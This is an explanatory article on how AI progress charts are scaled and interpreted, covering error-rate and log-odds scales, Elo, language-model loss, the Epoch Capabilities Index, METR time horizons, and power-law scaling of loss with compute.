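# Linear and Log-Linear Progress on Machine Learning Metrics and the Returns to Research Effort

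## What the straight lines are and why returns are read from them

Researchers track progress in machine learning by plotting a measure of performance against time, or against the resources that went into each system. On many of these charts the points lie close to a straight line. The ratings of chess programs rose by roughly the same amount each year for decades, and composite scores for language models have recently done much the same. Some people conclude from such lines that progress is steady, others that the returns to further spending are collapsing, and others that an acceleration is near. Much of the disagreement is about what the axes measure and what "returns" means, so it would remain even if everyone accepted the same data.

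*Performance Trends in AI* (January 2017), a post by the blogger Sarah Constantin, gathered results on a range of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. On ImageNet, a program labels photographs, and its score is the percentage it labels correctly. ImageNet accuracy rose sharply in 2012 with the arrival of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and then levelled off, and Constantin wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down. A correction was later added to the top of the post. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so a program that is already right most of the time has little room to raise its score, even if its error rate is falling fast.

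Constantin's remedy was to plot the negative logarithm of the error rate. If a program's error rate halves every year, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%, its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and 95%. The yearly gain in accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 10 to 5, but the negative base-2 logarithm of the error rate rises by one unit every year, from 1.32 to 2.32, 3.32 and 4.32. On this kind of scale, ImageNet results from 2010 to 2016 rose roughly linearly, apart from the jump in 2012.

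The following month Constantin redrew six image-recognition benchmarks the same way. Nearly all rose steadily and some were clearly linear, much like the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs, which predict how often one player will beat another. The possible exception was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its best error rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, and to 0.21% within twenty. The first halving took about five years and the second about fifteen, so progress on MNIST slowed even on a logarithmic scale.

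Constantin concluded from the straight lines that returns to computing power were roughly linear, and that marginal returns to GPUs (the chips that train neural networks) had been "more or less constant, not falling". On this view, adding more chips would keep producing steady improvement. Whether that follows from the lines depends on how the quantities on the chart are related.

### A metric, its inputs and time

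A progress chart draws on three quantities: a metric, the inputs that developers supply, and time. Most charts show only two, so readers have to guess the third.

The metric may be a single benchmark score or a composite. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a composite called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score, fitted statistically to results on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines benchmarks of different difficulty this way to get a longer series, and finds a linear increase over time. The method does not assume any relation between computing power and performance, so the straight line does not come from such an assumption.

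Another metric is loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for one quarter, and 0 for certainty. Loss is the average penalty on text the model has not seen, and lower is better. Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4. Log-perplexity is another name for loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes it as a common measure for comparing developers. Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own loss curve and a list of the metric's drawbacks. Loss describes a model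 after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

That omission can change how much progress there appears to be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The same two models score 126 and 153 on the ECI.

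The main input is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Data and research effort are also inputs. Because compute has grown by many factors of ten, people usually plot it on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

Progress can follow two kinds of straight line. It is linear when the metric changes by the same amount over equal periods of time, and log-linear when the metric changes by the same amount each time an input grows by the same factor. The best ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's estimate, from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A line's slope can also change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell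 by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026.

Sometimes the logarithm is on the vertical axis. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits lines to the logarithm of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A straight line on this scale means that the time horizon is growing exponentially. Ed Felten noted in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that this choice of scale is always available, because anyone can turn a linearly growing metric into an exponentially growing one by exponentiating it, and back again by taking the logarithm.

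### Each doubling buys the same, each chip buys less

Suppose a metric gains *b* points whenever its input doubles:

score = *a* + *b* log₂(input)

Here *a* is the score at one unit of input. Suppose also that the input doubles every *T* years, so that after *t* years it has grown from its starting level *I*₀ to *I*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*). The base-2 logarithm of that is log₂ *I*₀ + *t*/*T*. Put it into the first equation and

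score = (*a* + *b* log₂ *I*₀) + (*b*/*T*) × *t*

The bracketed term is constant, so the score rises in a straight line by *b*/*T* points a year. The logarithm in the returns cancels the exponential growth in the input. With *b* set at 5 points per doubling, the numbers are as follows.

| Input, as a multiple of the start | Points gained | Years taken if *T* = 0.5 | Years taken if *T* = 1 | Points per unit of input added in the last doubling |
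|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 0.625 |

If each doubling of the input adds exactly five points to a score, the score rises 10 points a year when the input doubles every six months and 5 points a year when it doubles every year. Somebody looking only at the chart over time might well blame the slower rise on falling returns, even though each doubling still adds five points and developers have only scaled up more slowly.

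Constantin's inference goes wrong in the last column. The posts assumed that Moore's law, the decades-long regular doubling of computing power, would continue. If compute grows exponentially while a metric improves linearly, each doubling of compute adds the same gain, so each additional chip adds less. At sixteen times the starting compute, one more chip adds a sixteenth of what it added at the start.

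The January post noted that exponential growth in hardware gave the Go program AlphaGo only roughly linear growth in Elo, or even less. It still summed up games as a case of linear returns, because it had switched to measuring performance by converting Elo back into relative winning odds, which multiply by ten for every 400 points. On that scale, exponential input does give exponential output, but returns are linear only if the two grow at the same rate. In chess data from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which cover programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times the computing power went with 242 more Elo points, or about four times the odds. Returns therefore diminish even on this more favorable scale.

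The same data can be used to test the identity. Computing power in chess grew 38% a year, doubling every 2.15 years. A gain of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power is 73 points per doubling, which implies 34 points a year. The recorded average was 37.6. In weather forecasting, Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit, and that computing power grew 48% a year. Over the 45 years from 1972, that implies a fall in error of about 2.5 degrees. The actual fall was 2.8 degrees, from 5.8 to 3.0.

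The agreement is weak evidence that compute caused the gains. When a score and the logarithm of compute both rise steadily over time, the product of the two fitted slopes will be close to the yearly trend whatever caused the score to rise. Better algorithms introduced over the same period as faster chips would produce the same figures. Thompson and colleagues instead base the causal claim on engineering tests, such as running a weather model for twice as long to see whether the forecast improves. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue had also planned on about 200 Elo points per tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 in the historical record.

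A chart of score against time shows only the ratio *b*/*T*. A gain of 10 points a year could come from 5 points per doubling with a doubling every six months, or from 20 points per doubling with a doubling every two years. The ECI line alone is therefore not enough to determine the returns to compute.

A flat line is no better as a guide to returns. At the oil company BP, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drilling success rate 43 percentage points higher, but the success rate at fixed computing power fell by 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. By those estimates, BP had to slightly more than double its computing power every year to keep its success rate constant.

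A straight line over time also requires the input to keep multiplying. In the example above, if developers begin with one unit and add one more each year, they gain 5 points in the first year and 0.7 in the tenth.

### Returns to compute, to research and to money

In the equation, returns to compute are the number *b*. People describe it in opposite ways, depending on the scale they use and whether they are thinking of the next chip or the next doubling. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, speaks of "sharply diminishing returns". By its figures, raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifts the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests from about 65% to 75%, while a billion dollars would reach about 80% and a trillion only 90%. But the first tenfold increase also removes 29% of the failures, the second 20%, and each of the next three about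 21%, which on Constantin's scale is not far from a straight line after the first step. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch, told *Time* that around 2010 people realised that with bigger models "you will actually not get diminishing returns". That is wrong per chip but defensible as a description of what happens each time developers multiply the scale.

Returns to research effort relate a different input to a different output. The input is the researchers, experimental compute, and AI systems used to find better methods. The output is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a fixed level of performance requires compared with an earlier date. The usual measure of returns, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Thompson and colleagues make the same distinction between a production function, which relates inputs to performance,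 and an ideas production function, which relates research to the growth of knowledge. They estimate only the production function.

The value of *b* does not determine *r*. In the simplest case, a better method lets each chip do the work of several, which shortens *T* and leaves *b* unchanged. If physical compute and efficiency each double every year, then effective compute, the product of the two, doubles every six months, and the score in the table rises twice as fast. CSET's summary gives an example of this. Record pass rates had already exceeded its projections because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

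Economic returns compare what an improvement is worth with what it cost. In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman (2025) accepts that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, but holds that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". Thompson and colleagues start from the same logarithmic relationship but expect poor economic returns. As Moore's law gives out, exponentially more compute costs exponentially more money, and they think few buyers will find that attractive.

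The financial return on compute depends on how much each extra point is worth. Assuming each doubling of compute still adds 5 points and the price of compute stays fixed, revenue keeps pace with cost indefinitely if five more points double what customers will pay. If five points triple it, each round of spending earns a better return than the last, even though the score still rises logarithmically with compute. Altman, who runs OpenAI and has an interest in continued investment, offers no measurement for the stronger claim. The logarithmic relationship does not settle the question for either side, and CSET acknowledges that a small gain in performance may unlock a valuable or dangerous capability.

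Drawing a conclusion about any of these returns from a chart takes several steps, in order. The first is to check the scale, because slowdown and acceleration mean little unless a unit is worth about the same at both ends of the axis. The second is to explain the shape, since the logarithmic rule above is an assumption, and loss in particular tends to follow a power law in compute. The third is to test whether the slope has really changed or a few recent models happen to sit above the line. The fourth is to divide any real change among compute, data and better methods, which is necessary for estimating *r*. The fifth is to translate points on an index into work that a model can do. Forecasting comes last because it depends on all the earlier steps and on a guess about what happens when the inputs stop growing so fast or when AI systems do the research themselves.

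## Choosing a measure of progress and its scale

Saying that progress is slowing means comparing one gain with another, which works only if a unit represents the same amount at both places on the scale. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. Celsius is one, since warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as warming from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. A claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another also needs a scale with a true zero, as Kelvin, length and duration have.

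Common measures of progress differ in what counts as an equal step, and each stops distinguishing good models from better ones at some point.

### Percentages, errors and odds

Percent correct is the simplest measure, and its unit is one more question right in every hundred. Questions differ in difficulty, so the last ten points may be much harder to gain than the first ten. Scores are also unreliable at both ends of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much stronger. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores 25% on average, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%.

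Constantin's scale is −log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction correct, so one unit is a halving of the errors. In theory it has no upper limit. On a test of 200 questions, though, going from 100 errors to 99 adds about a seventieth of a unit, while going from two errors to one adds a whole unit, and that one question may be due to luck. The scale also hardly changes when weak models improve. A model that goes from 1% to 2% correct has doubled its successes, but its error rate has only fallen from 99% to 98%.

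Log-odds, log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are symmetric between low and high accuracy. Each additional unit doubles the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The steps from 1% to 2% and from 98% to 99% are therefore equal, at a little over one unit each. Estimates are still poor near 0% and 100%, where the ratio depends on a handful of questions.

Elo ratings apply the same idea to contests. If two players have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the chance that A beats B is

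P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a 64% chance of winning, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. The lead equals 400 × log₁₀(odds of winning), so Elo is log-odds in different units, and each doubling of the odds adds about 120 points.

Suppose successive models, one year apart, score 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% on the same test. The last column gives each model's Elo lead over the test, as if the test were an opponent.

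| Accuracy | Gain in points | −log₂(error rate) | Gain | log₂(odds) | Gain | Elo lead over the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | – | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 2.32 | 1.32 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 241 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 3.17 | 1.17 | 382 |
| 95% | 5 | 4.32 | 1.00 | 4.25 | 1.08 | 512 |

The yearly gain in percentage points has shrunk to a sixth of its initial size. In halvings of the error rate, the gain fell by a quarter and then held steady. In log-odds, it fell by nearly half and then slightly further. The two logarithmic scales nearly match on the last step because the odds are close to one divided by the error rate once most answers are right. They differ on the first step, so the slowdown after the first year is much sharper in log-odds.

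There is a good case for treating Elo as an interval scale, because 100 extra points multiply a player's odds by the same factor against every opponent, provided the Elo formula describes the game. However, Elo measures only winning, and estimating ratings accurately requires opponents of similar strength. A player with an 800-point lead wins 99% of the time and one with a 1,200-point lead wins 99.9%, so telling the two leads apart takes hundreds of games. The best chess engines draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that their tournaments start from positions that favor one side.

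Loss is also logarithmic. It is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of a text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right token rather than the share of answers that are right. If the loss falls by 0.1, the geometric mean of these probabilities rises by about 10.5%. Loss has a true zero and an exact unit. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because writers are not perfectly predictable, and the gaps between models narrow as they approach the lowest achievable loss. Losses on different texts, or on the same text split into different tokens, are not directly comparable.

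Loss measures prediction in exact units, but these are not units of ability. Similarly, reaction time is measured in seconds and is loosely related to human intelligence, but reacting twice as fast does not make a person twice as intelligent. How a given fall in loss affects a model's other abilities has to be tested separately.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI is meant to get round the limited range of any one test. It assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predicts

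score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, so models go from failing to mastering it over a narrow range of capability. The formula is close to Elo's, with a test in place of the opponent.

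Benchmarks join up through the models that have taken more than one of them. Take an easy and a hard benchmark, both with a slope of 0.2 per point, and three models:

- Model X takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%.
- Model Y takes both, and scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one.
- Model Z takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%.

A score of 88% corresponds to *α* × (*C* − *D*) = 2 and a score of 12% to −2, so Y is 10 points above the easy benchmark and 10 points below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points above the easy one, and Z is 20 points above X, even though X and Z have no test in common.

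The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index draws on Epoch AI's list of 41 benchmarks.

The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper therefore set the difficulty of one old benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The published index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's score being 15% higher does not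 mean that GPT-5 is 15% better.

An interval scale can have an arbitrary zero, and Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this spacing depends on the choice of a logistic curve, and another curve fits the data about as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve, and was about as good at predicting scores left out of the fit. The two curves give different spacings. A rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark represents about the same gain in capability as a rise from 90% to 93% on the logistic curve, but more than three times as large a gain on the straight line.

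The varying slopes add a complication. If all benchmarks had the same slope, one point of capability would add the same log-odds on every test, just as 100 Elo points do against every opponent. Test designers call this equal-slope version the Rasch model, and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, uses it for its English test for controllers. Letting the slopes differ would fit the controllers' answers slightly better, but people and questions would no longer share a scale that stays the same whichever questions are used. The ECI uses different slopes despite this because AI benchmarks differ so much in the range they cover.

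Even so, the broad outline of the index does not depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Refitting it on random subsets of them gave a median rise of 0.54 of the paper's units a year, against 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the refits fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Comparisons between distant parts of the scale are less reliable. The paper's longer series puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, although many people were more impressed by the earlier one. The paper's explanations are that GPT-5 followed a string of intermediate releases and that scores for older models are sparse. Both are plausible, but no independent measurement of the two steps exists to test them.

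A single capability number also averages over different skills. Claude models do better on a software benchmark than their general capability predicts, and worse on one that involves recognising places from images. Adding more coding tests to the index will raise the scores of models that are good at coding, even though the models haven't changed. Such a shift in the mix of tests is one proposed explanation for the apparent acceleration in 2024.

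The ECI has no maximum, but its estimate for a model is only as precise as the benchmarks near that model's level, so the index will keep working only if people keep writing harder tests. *a benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, estimates this precision for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The logistic curve relating ECI to score is about a fifth as steep at 95% as at 50%, so the same scatter in scores produces about five times the uncertainty in capability. The post warns that scores scatter less near the ends of the curve, so the margin of 4 is probably too wide.

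### How a time horizon is fitted

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, one of the researchers explains that they wanted a vertical axis that would remain useful for longer than a single benchmark. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of several files probably holds a password, which GPT-2 could do. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced person a few minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal table of word representations has been scrambled takes an engineer about eight hours.

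METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person does not dominate. Where nobody has succeeded, or nobody has tried, a researcher estimates the time. Each model then attempts each task several times. In a post of March 2026 on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

P(success) = σ(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

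Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h* the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Equivalently, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*. With a horizon of two hours and *β* = 1, the odds are even on a two-hour task, 2 to 1 on a one-hour task and 4 to 1 on a half-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the 80% time horizon is half an hour. If *β* is 0.5 and *h* is still two hours, success falls off more slowly with task length, and the 80% horizon is only seven and a half minutes.

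The four test results in the table show progress slowing sharply in percentage points, but the same results can show it accelerating when converted to time horizons. Suppose every question on the test takes a person one hour and *β* is 1. The time horizon in hours then equals the odds of success. Accuracies of 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% become horizons of 1, 4, 9 and 19 hours, so the yearly gains are 3, 5 and 10 hours.

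A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and the success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the kind of work, and this one is based mostly on software tasks. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer.

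Models occasionally fail very short tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

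Human times are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how this uncertainty affects the results. A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grew with task length would change the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, a likely cause of such an error.

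The growth rate of the time horizon is much less stable if the definition of the horizon changes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers, who also fail more often on longer tasks. That length doubled every 1.9 months over a period when the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months.

The natural choice for plotting the horizon is a logarithmic axis, where each unit is one doubling. This is not quite an interval scale of difficulty for AI systems, because some doublings of human time make a task harder for them than others do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits the shape of this relation to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and outside that range it rises nearly linearly with the logarithm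 of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The measure becomes unreliable for the most capable models because too few tasks are hard enough for them. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or longer, but within weeks that was too few. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

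*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update, states in its full title that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one new task was to design evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the models' results useful. Success on such tasks depends on someone's judgment, so extending the scale to longer tasks has partly meant accepting a less objective pass mark.

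### The case that capability has no good vertical axis

The ECI and the time horizon are probably the two most quoted summaries of AI progress. They describe much the same models over much the same years, and each can be converted into the other. But the ECI's chart is a straight line, which suggests steady improvement, while the time horizon, plotted in hours, curves upward ever more steeply.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a straight line between its capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both. On the held-out models, capability accounted for 85% of the variation. On the scale of the published index, the ECI, Epoch found at launch that each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about five points. A rise of 14 points a year therefore corresponds to 2.8 doublings a year, or one about every four months, which is also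 the pace METR has found in recent years. Linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon thus describe the same trend.

Something similar happens in METR's own data, where the same progress looks linear on a chart of raw scores and exponential on a chart of time horizons. Imagine a suite of eleven tasks that take people 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on up to 1,024, and a model that can do all of them up to a certain length. Each further task it can do adds about nine percentage points to its raw score and doubles its horizon. On the real suite, each doubling corresponds to about six points. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tests a cruder method that estimates the horizon from a model's overall success rate and the human task times, ignoring which tasks the model passed. The results are usually within 25% of those from the full method. The logarithm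 of the horizon is thus close to a linear function of the raw score.

One argument for taking the exponential curve as the measure of capability is that hours are a real unit, while percentage scores depend on how the test was put together. The opposing argument is that human time itself grows exponentially with difficulty. An adult recalls a multiplication fact in a second, but might need weeks with the textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. Psychologists who model how long people take on test questions commonly assume that equal steps in difficulty multiply the time by the same factor. If that is right, the exponential shape comes from how long people take on tasks, and a model improving at a constant rate would still produce it.

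Measuring capability in hours also implies that it grew more in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 than it had from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, which few would accept. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve. The error bars are wide, but the same implication follows from any release that more than doubles the horizon.

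Returning to the ECI does not help, because its even spacing came from the logistic curve. IQ has the same weakness. Its designers fit scores to a bell curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by convention, and no further observation could show that they are equal amounts of intelligence. On this argument, neither the straight line nor the curve is a fact about capability, because the data only put the models in order and the shape comes from the choice of axis.

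### What survives a change of scale

The argument succeeds against anyone who reads the shape of a curve as the shape of capability. It leaves a good deal standing.

Human time is a meaningful measure of tasks whether or not it measures capability, because employers buy work by the hour. Finding that models can complete software tasks of a certain length is informative about software tasks, even if it doesn't generalize beyond them. METR's results also could have come out differently. METR chose tasks with a wide range of lengths, but that choice did not determine whether a model's success would fall smoothly with length, or whether successive models would reach longer tasks at a steady rate. We even have a reason to expect task lengths to grow by multiplication. A larger task often consists of several smaller ones, as a trip to buy groceries consists of a drive, some shopping and a drive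 back, so each level up multiplies the number of steps.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised a harder problem with using human time to measure difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation if you know how, but most people would call the equation harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave out expertise, which other benchmarks already cover, and get closer to measuring something like the number of actions a task requires. This is a defensible choice, but it measures something narrower than capability.

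Rescaling a metric so that higher scores stay higher does not change the ranking of scores, or the time and compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If one developer reaches a level eight months after another, the lag is eight months whether the vertical axis shows ECI points, hours or log-odds. Algorithmic efficiency, measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed level, likewise does not depend on how the axis is spaced.

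Sudden changes of pace survive rescaling better than gradual ones. If a score rises by 10 points a year and then abruptly by 20, any smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and after the change by the same factor, so the change stays on the same date and the pace still doubles there. A gentle upward curve, however, may become straight when the score is put on a logarithmic scale. Even a sudden change can be an artifact of the scale if the scale itself has a kink, for instance where one set of tasks gives way to another that spreads models further apart.

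A scale can also be good for one purpose without being the true one. Elo ratings, for example, are excellent for predicting who will win. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree between their fixed points because the two liquids expand slightly differently as they warm, but both were useful long before physicists had a theory of temperature to correct them. AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability yet, and may never have one, because "capability" may be a loose name for many abilities that do not add up to a single quantity.

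The choice of scale should depend on the conclusion being drawn. For someone who pays people to catch a model's mistakes, the error rate matters, and a move from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the work. For someone deciding which jobs to hand over, the time horizon is a better measure, at whatever reliability the job needs, which will often be 80% or more. Claims about the pace of progress in general have no natural unit, so they should hold on at least two scales. Both scales should have a sensible meaning, because almost any claim about pace fails on some contrived scale.

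The claim that progress slowed to a sixth of its old pace fails this check for the model that went from 50% to 95%, because its errors halved in each of the last two years. The claim that AI progress is exponential holds for the time horizon in hours but not for the ECI. It is safer to say that since late 2024 the best models have improved at least as fast as before. The ECI has risen in a straight line over that period, which corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate and so grows by more hours each year.

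## Working out why the curve is straight

The ECI has risen in a straight line since late 2024, and at least six processes could produce that line. They lead to different expectations about what happens when developers add compute more slowly or put more effort into research. Some make a metric linear in the logarithm of an input, others make it linear in time, and more than one may contribute to the same trend.

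### A power law with a small exponent

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found one between a language model's loss and the compute used to train it, provided that developers choose the best model size for each budget:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050

Here *C* is compute and *C*₀ is a constant. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, so after two increases a loss of 1 falls to 0.891 and then to 0.794. A straight line from 1 to 0.794 passes through 0.897 at the midpoint, less than 1% above the curve. On a semi-log chart, where only compute has a logarithmic axis, the bend over this range would be too small to notice.

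The bend is clear over all eight factors of ten, as the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.109 and the eighth by only 0.049. A truly log-linear decline would keep subtracting 0.109 and reach zero loss after about nine tenfold increases, which is impossible on ordinary text. A power law is easiest to identify over a wide range of compute with both axes on a logarithmic scale, where its points form a straight line. The choice of text affects the shape less, since Kaplan and colleagues found that moving to a different kind of text changed the loss by a roughly constant amount.

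The formula above also heads towards zero, only more slowly, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend would have to flatten first. Later versions add a floor:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *K* × *C*^(−*κ*)

*E* is the irreducible loss, the lowest that any model can reach, and the power law applies only to the excess above it. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives the usual derivation. One part of the excess shrinks as *N*^(−*α*), where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the other shrinks as *D*^(−*β*), where *D* is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. Choosing the best *N* and *D* for each compute budget gives the exponent *κ* = *αβ*/(*α* + *β*), so if *α* and *β* are both one third, *κ* is one sixth.

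The floor accounts for much of the difference between one sixth and 0.05. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving it out can make an exponent look less than half its true size. If 70% of a model's loss is irreducible and *κ* is one sixth, ten times the compute cuts the other 30% by 32%. The total loss falls from 1 to 0.904, close to the 0.891 given by the simpler law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. After four tenfold increases, however, the law with a floor gives 0.765 and the simpler law gives 0.631.

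*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares several laws fitted to real models. It finds that their slopes look similar between roughly 10^19 and 10^22 operations, where much of its data lies, but diverge strongly outside that range. A straight stretch in the middle is therefore poor evidence of where the floor is or how soon the curve will flatten.

### Where the power law comes from

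One family of theories traces the power law to the data. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, such as recalling a particular fact or adding two numbers. The *k*th most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^(−(*α*+1)). Models learn the common skills first because those reduce the loss most. After *n* skills, the excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills still missing:

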